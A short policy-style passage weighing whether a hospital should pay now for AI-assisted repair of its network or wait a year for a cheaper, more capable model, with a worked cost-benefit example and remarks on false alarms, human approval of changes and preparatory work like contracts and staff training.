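Whether to wait depends on what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose a hospital can pay $200,000 to have its network repaired now, or $20,000 in a year, when a better model can do more of the work. A successful attack would cost it $10 million. Waiting saves $180,000, so it makes financial sense only if it raises the chance of a successful attack during that year by less than 1.8 percentage points. Counting the harm to patients would strengthen the case for repairing the network now.

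The price may also fall more slowly than the hospital expects. In AISI's search of its own platform, model fees were low, but engineers had to sort through the reports. A better model should produce fewer false alarms, but someone will still have to approve changes to machines that patients depend on.

People can start on contracts, staff training and agreements between governments now, even if they expect to replace the model within months. The hospital can keep its planted flaws, its records of what earlier tools missed and its trained engineer when it changes to a new model. If it waits for that model before doing any of this, it may take another year to start using a much better tool.
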